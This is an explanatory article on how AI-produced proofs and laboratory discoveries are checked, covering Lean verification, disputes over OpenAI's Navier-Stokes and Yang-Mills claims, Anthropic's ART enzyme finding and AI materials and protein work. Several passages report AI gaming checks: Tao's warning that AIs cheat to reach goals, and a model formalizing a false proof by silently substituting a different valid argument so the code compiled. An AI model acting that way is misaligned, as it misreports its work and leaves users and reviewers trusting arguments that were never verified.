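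The disagreement is partly about what an open problem is for. Someone who mainly wants to know whether a conjecture is true has little reason to complain about a correct proof from a machine, but someone who values the problem as a way of developing ideas loses something unless people can learn as much from the machine's proof. Sometimes they can. While trying to understand Astra's disproof of Erdős's 1931 conjecture, Bloom recast the argument in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this version more natural.

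But Bloom had only five solutions to explain, and he already knew the problems well. Nobody can do the same for 722 manuscripts in a few weeks. The objection therefore applies much more to how OpenAI released its results than to testing AI on open problems. A tester who used 68 problems and paid specialists to explain the solutions would do less damage, though the test could still harm a doctoral student working on one of those problems. First Proof largely avoids this because its contributors have already solved their questions, but for the same reason a correct answer usually adds less to mathematics.

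## How can an AI-written proof be checked?

People can check an AI-written proof by reading it, and a computer can check it once somebody has translated it into Lean. Readers miss errors, especially when the proof is long and fluently written. Lean catches practically all logical errors, but it confirms only the theorem stated in the code, which may differ from the one the company announced.

### Checking by reading

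A referee checks whether each step of a proof follows from what came before. This works fairly well for catching serious errors. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* recounts that after Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993, a reviewer found a flaw that took Wiles another year to repair. Smaller errors often get through. The startup Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages, into Lean. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Axiom says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

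Fluent writing makes a referee's job harder. Terence Tao of UCLA told Live Science that terrible mathematicians used to write mathematics terribly too, and emphasised the wrong things. Referees who noticed this knew to be careful. Language models write confidently whether or not the argument works, so referees have lost that warning.

Reviewers also have far more to read. First Proof's second batch needed thirty specialists for 39 solutions. At the same rate, the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October would need about 555 specialists. Long proofs can take years to check even when a person wrote them. In 2013 Harald Helfgott claimed to have proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. His argument eventually grew to more than 500 pages, and it was formally checked only in November 2026.

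Even a careful reviewer will accept many false proofs if most of the proofs that arrive are false. Suppose that 1,000 proofs arrive and 20% of them are correct. The reviewer passes 98% of the correct ones and 5% of the false ones:

- Of the 200 correct proofs, 196 pass.
- Of the 800 false proofs, 40 pass.

Of the 236 accepted proofs, 40, or about 17%, are false. If 80% of the submissions had been correct, the same reviewer would have accepted 784 correct proofs and 10 false ones, so just over 1% of the accepted proofs would have been false. In the original case, if the reviewer rushed because there were so many submissions and accepted 15% of the false proofs, 38% of the accepted proofs would be false.

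If a second reviewer's mistakes were independent of the first's, only 0.25% of false proofs would get past both. The real share is probably higher, because a passage persuasive enough to fool one expert has a good chance of fooling another.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean doesn't care how persuasive a proof is. This very small example shows the parts of a Lean file:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k : Nat, n = 2 * k

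theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

1. **Definition.** The first line fixes what "even" means: a whole number *n* is even if it is twice some whole number *k*.
2. **Statement.** The part from `theorem` to `:=` is the claim that if *a* and *b* are even, then so is *a* + *b*.
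3. **Proof.** The remaining lines take the number *k* that is half of *a* and the number *m* that is half of *b*, and offer *k* + *m* as half of *a* + *b*. The word `omega` calls a tactic, a program that looks for routine steps so that the author needn't write them out.
4. **Check.** Lean expands all this into elementary logical steps, and a small part of the program called the kernel checks every one.

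Only the kernel has to be trustworthy, because it rejects any false step that a tactic or an AI model suggests. Tau Ceti, a mathematics library for which AI systems write the Lean code and people set the direction, relies on the kernel to reject false steps.

Every proof also starts from assumptions. Lean has three logical axioms of its own, and a file can add more. A file can also contain the word `sorry`, a placeholder that lets an author skip a step. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on and shows whether it relies on `sorry`. Such assumptions can be legitimate. *Formalization of quantum field theory* (Douglas, 2026) announced a formal construction of the simplest kind of quantum field and stated that it was complete except for three assumed theorems.

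An assumption can also be a condition in the theorem's statement. `#print axioms` doesn't list such conditions, so a reader who checks only that list would miss them. The *seiberg-witten* package in Reservoir, the public index of Lean code, formalizes a famous physics argument that nobody has proved rigorously. It openly includes the unproved physical ideas as named conditions of the theorem, and Lean can then confirm that the conclusion follows if those conditions hold.

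Tao warns that AIs "will cheat like crazy to achieve the goal", so anyone who runs code from an AI also has to guard against tricks. One benchmark on Reservoir keeps the statement to be proved in a separate file from the submitted proof. The proof runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and a program called comparator checks it against the original statement.

Until recently, translating a long proof into Lean took experts years. AI systems can now do much of this work, which mathematicians call autoformalization. Autoformalization was still unreliable in the spring of 2026, when Meta's attempt to formalize 26 textbooks turned out to be full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine. In September, a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's last theorem in 11 days, in about 13 million lines of code, and experts concluded that it worked. By November, Anthropic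 had cut the time to 30 hours. If this progress continues, Lean could take over much of the checking that referees can't keep up with.

### What "verified in Lean" leaves open

When a company announces that Lean has verified its result, there are three separate questions to ask:

1. Is the formal proof valid? Lean answers this.
2. Is the formal theorem the one that the company announced? This is called statement fidelity, and a person has to judge it by reading the definitions and the statement.
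3. Does the formal proof match the written one? Somebody has to compare the two.

The example above shows how statement fidelity can fail. If the author mistypes the definition of "even" as `n = 1 * k`, every number counts as even, and Lean will accept a proof that 7 is even. The proof is logically valid, but "even" no longer has the meaning readers expect.

The definitions behind a research theorem are much harder to judge. *New Member* (Washburn, 2025) asked in July 2025 for feedback on a Lean proof of the entire Yang–Mills problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, with no added axioms and no `sorry`. The proof had 9,250 lines and rested on a framework Washburn had developed himself. Its final theorem is named `yang_mills_existence_and_mass_gap`, but what the theorem means depends on how the file defines a gauge field and a pure Yang–Mills theory. Mathematicians still regard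 the problem as open.

A mismatch between the written proof and the formal one is a different sort of failure. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a true claim with a false proof. The claim was that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That can't be right, because at x = 0 it gives −1, while p(0) is 1. When the researchers asked Astra to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The code compiled, so a careless user could have concluded that the original argument was sound.

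Bastounis and colleagues attribute the problem to how success is defined. The AI revises its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean checks the proof only against the formal statement, not against the original argument. If the original argument is wrong, the AI can succeed only by finding a different one.

### Navier–Stokes: a valid theorem and a different paper

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time while its total energy stays finite. An internal model found the argument. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then spent 17 hours producing and checking the Lean version.

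Mathematicians accepted the result quickly for such a famous problem. When the news broke on 8 September, TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* noted that there was no independent verdict. Two days later, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) said only that the problem "may finally have been resolved". By 22 September, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University reported a consensus that the proof was correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). He based this on the code having compiled, because readers still could not follow the 166-page paper.

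The formal theorem also seems to be the right one. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, one of the three researchers who tested Astra on the false proof, told Hindustan Times that the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. But there is some disagreement about whether the official problem is the right question. It contains four statements, and a proof of any of them counts as a solution. Statement A is that a fluid with no outside force always keeps flowing smoothly. Statement C is that a fluid with a smooth outside force can stop flowing smoothly. Statements B and D are versions of A and C for a space that repeats like wallpaper. OpenAI says it has proved C and D.

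A and C could both be true, because a fluid might break down only when an outside force pushes it. Scientific American reported that the problem is solved as written, but that many experts think of it without the force, and some may say the proof uses a loophole. The Clay Mathematics Institute would have to decide whether that matters. It waits at least two years after a proof is published, so a decision is probably years away. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

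The problem is in the written paper. OpenAI describes the contents of its code repository as formalizations of the results in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues compared the code with the paper and analyzed two places where they differ.

The simpler one concerns an equation of the form Nφ = F. Here F is a known function on a two-dimensional surface, N measures how fast a function changes in one fixed direction, and the task is to find φ. The paper and the code both show that if F is smooth enough, then φ is smooth too, but they need different amounts of smoothness:

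- Paper: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖φ‖ₘ is the largest value that φ or any of its first *m* derivatives takes, and C and K are constants that can depend on *m* but not on F. In the paper, bounding *m* derivatives of φ requires a bound on *m* + 4 derivatives of F. The Lean version requires a bound on *m* + 5, so it is weaker.

The extra derivative comes from how each proof adds up waves. Both write F as a sum of waves with frequencies k, and each bounded derivative of F makes the high-frequency waves smaller by a factor of about |k|. Solving for φ uses up one such factor. The paper uses three more, which leaves terms of size (1 + |k|)⁻³. In two dimensions, the sum of these terms is finite if the power is greater than 2, so three is enough. The Lean proof uses four, one more than necessary.

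At the other place, both the bound and the argument are different. The paper bounds the effect of pressure using the size of the difference between two possible flows, while the bound in the Lean code also depends on how sharply that difference varies from point to point. The paper gets its bound by citing a known theorem about certain operators. The Lean proof uses a more elementary fact instead, probably because somebody would have to formalize the cited theorem before a Lean proof could rely on it, so an AI will tend to choose a proof that uses simpler facts.

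OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs, Hindustan Times reports. That is quite possibly true, but by saying so OpenAI also concedes that the Lean check doesn't cover the argument in the paper.

The mismatch between the written proof and the Lean code creates a practical risk for anyone who wants to build on the paper. For example, a mathematician who uses the *m* + 4 bound is relying on a line that the Lean code doesn't establish, even though OpenAI presented the whole result as formally verified. The theorem is still proved, because the Lean proof is valid despite the mismatch. The mismatch also doesn't show that the written proof is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether it is correct. People who formalize their own papers often change details too.

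Companies could look for such mismatches before they publish. When the researchers asked Astra about each of these two places, it described the differences in just over three minutes, although their prompts specified where to look. Confirming the differences by hand was slow and delicate. The researchers haven't examined OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations in the same detail, but they expect to find substantial mismatches there too.

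They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which asks whether any given computer program will eventually stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so no method is guaranteed to work on every possible text. It's still possible to check one particular paper, as they did.

Translating the Lean proof back into English would give readers a paper whose argument was meant to match the code, but somebody would still have to check the new translation.

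### Yang–Mills: is it the right theorem?

The argument over the Yang–Mills problem has mostly been about statement fidelity. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The prize problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object and that it has a mass gap, meaning its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that it had proved the existence part. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, quoted the announcement in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). According to OpenAI, its models had a written proof by 9 September and finished the Lean version on 16 October.

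OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five physicists led by David Gross. In its statement of 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee said it was checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the code were standard, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one. Mint reported that a week later the committee declared itself satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean. The members said of the 1,147-page written proof that they "do not claim to fully understand" it.

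The committee's statement of 25 November was more critical. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that the hard question for a problem like this is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

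A simpler theory shows how a theorem can be too weak in this way. Mathematicians have lists of axioms that any reasonable quantum field theory should satisfy. In *Formalization of QFT*, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) proved in Lean that the free field, a theory in which particles never interact, satisfies one such list in four dimensions. So a theorem stating only that some four-dimensional theory satisfies those axioms would already be true, and would have nothing to do with Yang–Mills. A proper theorem also has to connect the theory to the Yang–Mills equations. OpenAI's first version was presumably much closer to a proper theorem, since the committee called it only a bit too weak. But anyone who only ran the code would have missed the gap, because the code compiled anyway.

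OpenAI convened the committee, and one member, Michael Douglas, had welcomed the company's October manuscripts as the start of a new era, so the committee's criticisms are more credible than its approval. Still, it has well-qualified members. Douglas had led the free-field formalization, and another member, Arthur Jaffe, co-wrote the official description of the prize problem with the physicist Edward Witten.

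Woit thinks the result fails by the standard of that description. He objects to how OpenAI's theory arises as a limit. Physicists first formulate Yang–Mills theory on a grid of points inside a finite box, where it is mathematically well defined. They then make the grid finer and the box larger, and hope that the approximations approach a single theory. A technique called compactness can show that some selection of the approximations approaches a limit, but not that every selection approaches the same one. For example, the numbers sin 1, sin 2, sin 3 and so on all lie between −1 and 1, so some selection of them must approach a limit, but other selections approach other limits.

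Jaffe and Witten's description of the prize problem excludes existence proofs by compactness unless other techniques establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap and the axioms. Woit argues that OpenAI has produced the excluded kind of proof. According to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, OpenAI acknowledges in its paper that it hasn't proved that there is a mass gap or that the limit is unique as the box grows. After the committee had released all the remaining material, Woit repeated in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that it is "simply untrue" that the result solves half of the prize problem.

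The committee's statement of 25 November defends its decision to withhold the material during the review, but doesn't answer this objection. Mint reports that the committee thinks the proof clears the first of the problem's two hurdles. Witten calls it a "very important milestone", which doesn't necessarily mean that it is half a solution.

The disagreement is about which properties of the limit are enough. If the exception in the description requires both the axioms and the mass gap, nobody who uses compactness can solve the existence half alone, and Woit is right. If proving the axioms is enough, OpenAI may have solved that half, provided the committee's stronger tests cover the axioms. Lean can't settle this, because the dispute is about how to read an English sentence from 2000. The description says that even a construction in a finite space "would represent a major breakthrough", so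 the result could be very important without being half of the prize problem.

OpenAI also claimed a rigorous existence proof for "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the theory of all known particles. Woit's complaint about this claim is easier to assess. He says the theory in the released material has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their masses. If he is right, a valid formal proof that the theory exists wouldn't support OpenAI's description of it. The committee released this part but marked it as unassessed.

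### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

James Maynard, the Oxford mathematician, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his own research, said that "the paper is not written for humans" and that it doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how an idea in one place feeds into another. He believes it could help the field after serious rewriting.

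The mismatch between the paper and the Lean code makes the rewriting harder. A mathematician stuck on a step in the paper would look for the same step in the code, where every detail has to be explicit. But in the places Hansen's team examined, the code contains a different argument.

Knowing that a theorem is true is sometimes very useful even if nobody understands the proof. Many results in number theory assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a valid proof of it would immediately make them unconditional. Similarly, a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis would immediately remove the basis for results that assume it.

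Navier–Stokes is different in that engineers already use the equations every day and are unlikely to stop because a very unusual flow makes them break down. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who was working on the problem himself, told NPR that deeper insight would give mathematicians "a new toolkit to understand complicated solutions to fluids". That could lead to better models of turbulence and aircraft lift. Such a toolkit has to come from the ideas in a proof, not just from knowing that the theorem is true.

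Witten says something similar about Yang–Mills theory. Physicists already trusted it because its predictions match experiments extremely well, so he doubts the existence proof will change how they work. A proof of the mass gap might, since it could help explain why quarks bind into protons and neutrons. He guesses that such a proof is "pretty far off".

Mathematicians have accepted proofs without fully understanding them before. The 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem relied on a computer to check thousands of cases, and confidence in it grew gradually. Kevin Buzzard told Live Science that some papers have twenty authors who each understand only their own part, and that this is fine. But somebody can explain each part of such a paper. The five physicists who reviewed the Yang–Mills proof didn't claim to fully understand it, even collectively.

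One way to tell whether people understand a proof is to see whether they can use its ideas on a new problem. For Navier–Stokes, the obvious new problem is a fluid with no outside force, which is the case many experts had in mind all along. Scientific American reports that the force is crucial to the method and that nobody knows whether the proof can work without it. The Lean code shows only that the argument works with the force. To judge whether it could work without the force, mathematicians first have to understand what the force does in the proof.

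## How can an AI-made laboratory discovery be checked?

Checking an AI-made laboratory discovery requires experiments, and one is rarely enough. A strong claim is backed by a prediction recorded before the experiment, good controls, a repeat by another group, and a search for earlier reports of the same finding. A claim about a medicine also needs trials in patients. Most AI discoveries announced so far have only some of this support.

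No program can verify a laboratory claim the way Lean verifies a proof. Lean can check a proof from the file alone, because a theorem follows from the definitions and axioms written there. Whether an enzyme copies RNA depends on what happens in a test tube, and a file can hold only someone's record of that. Software can recompute the statistics or compare a paper with its data, but it can't check whether the tube was labeled correctly.

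### The chain of checks

The times and costs below are rough, and they vary a lot between fields.

| Check | Usual time | Usual cost | Error it catches | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction recorded beforehand | Hours | Almost nothing | A hypothesis changed to fit the result | A wrong prediction |
| Experiment with controls | Days to months | Hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars | A wrong prediction, or an effect with another cause | Luck, and mistakes peculiar to one laboratory |
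| Replication by another group | Months to years | At least as much again | Luck and local mistakes | Mistakes that both groups share |
| Search for earlier discovery | Hours to weeks | Little | Rediscovery | Unpublished work |
| Trials in patients | Usually years | Millions to hundreds of millions of dollars | A treatment that fails or does harm | Rare or late side effects |

Recording the prediction matters more with AI because a model can generate hundreds of hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory tests 20 wrong hypotheses, and each test has a 5% chance of a positive result by luck. The chance of at least one positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. A paper about only the lucky one would look convincing, but a dated list would show readers that it was one of 20. To prove the date before revealing the list, a company can publish a hash, which is a short code computed from the file that practically no other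 file would produce, and then release the file after the experiment.

A control is a comparison that rules out other explanations. Say the chemists with the failing catalyst suspect that carbon deposits are blocking its surface. They burn the deposits off in hot air, and the catalyst works again. But heat alone might have restored it, so they also heat a second sample in nitrogen, which leaves most of the carbon in place. If that sample recovers too, the deposits probably weren't the cause.

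Replication is slow. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington et al., 2021) reports an eight-year project that repeated 50 experiments from 23 prominent papers. Where the original result was positive, the median effect in the repeat was 85% smaller.

Most drugs that pass laboratory tests still fail in people, and only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. Moore and colleagues (2018) estimated a median cost of $19 million for the decisive trials of drugs that US regulators approved in 2015 and 2016.

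One AI-designed drug has partly completed this process. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to target in a fatal lung disease and to design rentosertib, a molecule that blocks that protein. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 71 patients received the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest daily dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo. This result is encouraging, but the groups were so small that the confidence intervals overlap. The trial mainly tested safety, and only a larger one could show whether the drug works.

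### The enzyme system that Claude found

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) presented the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. The result concerns reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, a row of DNA repeats, called an array, holds the templates for RNA guides, which lead a cutting enzyme to matching DNA.

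Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes the search, which ran on the model Claude Mythos 5:

1. The scientists gave the agents one brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of proteins.
2. One agent planned and carried out each task and a second reviewed it. Agents could open new tasks as they went. This continued for 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions without human input.
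3. The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read.
4. One agent, on a side path, was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, it worked out how many repeats there were, checked whether any known system looked similar and searched for earlier papers.

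Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. It occurs in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of the reverse transcriptase gene, a partner gene and an array with 3 to 21 copies of a repeat, and has none of the cutting genes that accompany CRISPR arrays.

Noticing the repeats was the step that people would have found hardest to do at this scale. In Anthropic's preprint on the work, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out that ordinary search software sorts sequences by features chosen in advance, so it misses any oddity that nobody thought to list. An expert reading the DNA might notice one but can't read billions of sequences. The team supports its account with transcripts of the agents' sessions, which are much better evidence of the agents' contribution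 than a press release.

The laboratory work was narrower than the search. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* explains that Anthropic first used data from an experiment published in 2022, in which other scientists had recorded the RNA made during a phage infection but hadn't studied this system. The data showed that the repeats produced many small RNA molecules. According to Constantin, these made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. Anthropic's scientists then put the array into the bacterium *E. coli* and again found small RNAs from it, so the result doesn't depend on the 2022 data alone.

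Anthropic has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses these RNAs. Biologists could test both directly by purifying the enzyme, giving it the RNAs and the building blocks of DNA, and seeing whether it makes DNA. As a control, they could repeat the test with the enzyme's active site disabled. If DNA still appears, something else in the tube is making it. To find out what the system does for the phage, they could delete the array and see whether the phage still infects bacteria as well as before.

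Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the finding "preliminary" before the UN Security Council but said it might be a new gene-editing mechanism with uses in gene therapy, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told the reporters that the results were very interesting but "don't demonstrate gene editing". He was right, because the experiments show that the array produces RNA, and the rest is a hypothesis. Feng Zhang of MIT, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the finding "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released and said it merited further investigation.

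### Had somebody already found it?

Part of the system had already been described in print. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 paper in the Journal of Virology on a giant phage called MarsHill. That paper described a reverse transcriptase in the phage and, beside it, a stretch of DNA that codes for no protein. Anthropic's contribution was to recognise the repeats, connect them with the partner gene and propose that the three parts form a family of systems.

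A literature search can find a paper published in 2021, but not an unpublished thesis draft. Within days of the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). He says he first found the enzymes in 2022. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement, using the same 2022 infection data.

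Mestre had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript to Claude. According to Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), he told the Turkish news agency AA that extensions also gave Claude access to parts of his Google Drive and Slack messages. His group calls the system "jumbotrons". He says the overlap includes the same genes in the same viruses, not just similar protein families.

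According to The Insider, Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude had not trained on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them. Mestre doesn't accuse the company of deliberately taking his work, and he told reporters that he could not show it had. He thinks information about his project may somehow have reached the model in training, or the search may have involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. He finds the second explanation more plausible.

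Some public evidence supports the second possibility. Anthropic's scientists chose the enzyme family and the database, and Mestre says experts had prepared the data beforehand. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin wrote on his laboratory's blog, which Scripps News quotes, that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. He added that its lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR. None of this contradicts Anthropic's statement that the agents ran for 21.5 hours without human input, since the scientists made their choices before the agents started. The only public evidence for the first possibility is that Mestre used Claude and that the findings match, but outsiders can't rule it out because only Anthropic can search its training data.

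Dated drafts could establish whether Mestre's group was first, but not how Claude came to notice the repeats. Dividing the credit would take other methods.

If Mestre is right about the overlap, ART is less novel but more likely to be real, because two groups have picked out the same genes. This is not replication, because both groups used the same infection data, and a flaw in those data could have misled both. If his drafts reached the model, the two findings aren't independent. The *E. coli* experiment is separate evidence, and a third laboratory could repeat it. Hindustan Times also reports that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, which makes ART somewhat less surprising but doesn't confirm it.

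### Materials that were predicted, made and disputed

In November 2023, two teams announced large numbers of new materials, and chemists soon objected that many were not new or not useful. Google DeepMind's system GNoME predicts which crystals are stable. A crystal counts as stable if no other substance or mixture made from the same atoms has lower energy, since otherwise it would tend to break down into them. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) reported 2.2 million new structures and put 381,000 of them in the most stable group. Other scientists had already made 736 of the predicted structures independently, which is evidence that the predictions can be right, but nearly all the others were supported only by calculation.

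In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) reviewed the list as chemists and found little evidence of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements, such as promethium, that hardly anyone could use. They also objected to calling a compound a "material" when it had no demonstrated use. Google DeepMind stood by its paper.

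The other team went further and made its compounds, using the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California that mixed and heated powders for 17 days. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of its 58 target compounds. Software identified each product by comparing how the powder scattered X-rays with the pattern expected for the target.

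Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the products one at a time and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Their main objection was that the A-Lab's analysis overlooked disorder. For example, a predicted crystal may contain two metals, each with its own fixed positions, while in the real powder the two metals share the same positions at random. Chemists may have known the disordered compound for decades. The X-ray diffraction patterns of the two forms can look alike except for a few weak peaks that appear only when the metals are in order, and software that accepts a rough match will miss the difference. Leeman and colleagues thought that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered compounds.

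Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. The work showed that a robot can carry out recipes day and night, but not that the products were new. The experiments were real and the error was in the automated analysis of their results, so a claim can be wrong even after laboratory experiments. Reanalysing the patterns took much less work than making the compounds again, and it was possible only because the team had published its data.

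### A hypothesis that matched an unpublished experiment

Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose and rank hypotheses, had a better-controlled test in early 2025. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria inside a protein shell. They wanted to know how identical pieces end up in very different species. Their still-unpublished experiments had shown that the shells pick up tails from different phages, and the tail determines which bacteria a shell can enter.

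*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a mechanism of gene transfer crucial to bacterial evolution* (2025) describes how Penadés and colleagues gave their question to the co-scientist, which returned a ranked list of hypotheses two days later with their own answer at the top. The experiment came before the prediction, which is fine as long as the system couldn't see the result. The ranking also matters, because a system that offers enough hypotheses will eventually include the right one.

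The idea was less original than the early headlines implied. New Scientist reported in March 2025 that the co-scientist had received a 2023 paper by the same group, which already described how these pieces of DNA take phage tails. The group had missed that the tails can come from phages outside the cell. Penadés told the magazine that everything had already been published, but in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together. Combining published pieces correctly is useful, and the people who knew the subject best had not done it from the literature alone. But it is a smaller contribution than a hypothesis with no precedent. The comparison with years of laboratory work is also misleading, because the team spent most of that time finding out whether the idea was true.

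In both the Penadés and Mestre cases, a model reached a result that a laboratory already had but had not published. The match counted in the system's favour in Penadés's case because he knew what he had given it. Mestre had shared his work during ordinary use, so the match raised doubts about where the finding came from.

### Designs that outside laboratories tested

For some kinds of biology, outside laboratories can now test AI designs quickly. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target protein, as many drugs do. Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets in tests done by two outside laboratories, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts*.

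The success rate is quite different when counted by design rather than by target. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports overall hit rates of just over 20% for two Claude models, ranging from 90% on some targets to zero on others. The per-design and per-target figures are compatible because a target counts as a success if any design sticks to it. If each design had a 20% chance and Claude submitted 20 for a target, the chance of at least one hit would be 1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99%.

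Most of the targets were standard, so scientists can compare Claude's hit rates with published results, although the literature on those targets may also have helped Claude. Anthropic added two novel targets. Adaptyv Bio, a company that tests proteins, published a case study of the benchmark, in which it argues that AI should send designs to automated laboratories and learn from the measurements. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the binding measurements are still good evidence that some of the designs bind their targets. A protein that binds its target in a test may still be far from a drug, because it also has to reach the right tissue and do something useful there.

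AI-generated phage genomes have passed a laboratory test, but their novelty is disputed. A model trained on DNA generated altered genomes for ΦX174, a virus that infects *E. coli* and has 5,386 letters of DNA. Scientists tested nearly 300 of them, and 16 produced working viruses, according to Troitsky Variant's *Собрать и объяснить* (2026). The blogger eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, doubts that these should be called novel. She compares the project to training a model on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of one ballad, giving it the ballad's opening, and admiring the new poem it produces.

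The 16 viruses work, and her objection is only about how much they differ from what the model had already seen. Biologists can measure that by comparing sequences. Another group has since measured the effect of every single substitution in the ΦX174 genome, so scientists can also score models' predictions about it against real data.

### What a count of discoveries counts

A "discovery" can be a candidate that nobody has tested, a result from one laboratory, a finding that others have replicated, or something people can use. The numbers at these stages differ enormously. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and a laboratory tests them all with an experiment that detects 80% of the true ones and wrongly supports 5% of the false ones:

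- **Candidates:** 1,000.
- **Tested:** 125 pass, made up of 80 true hypotheses and 45 false ones, so 36% of them are wrong.
- **Replicated:** another group repeats those 125 with the same accuracy, and about 66 pass, of which only two are false.
- **New:** if a literature search then finds that 30 of the 66 were already known, 36 remain.
- **Useful:** perhaps two or three lead to something that people use.

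A company could describe this project as 1,000 discoveries or as three. The calculation also assumes that the second group's errors are independent of the first's. If both groups use the same contaminated cells, many of the 45 false results will pass again.

The real cases had reached different stages when their developers announced them:

| Case | Candidates | Passed a laboratory test | What remained open |
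|---|---|---|---|
| GNoME | 381,000 crystals | 736, made independently by others | Whether most of the rest can exist or have a use |
| A-Lab | 58 compounds | 41 claimed | Whether any was new |
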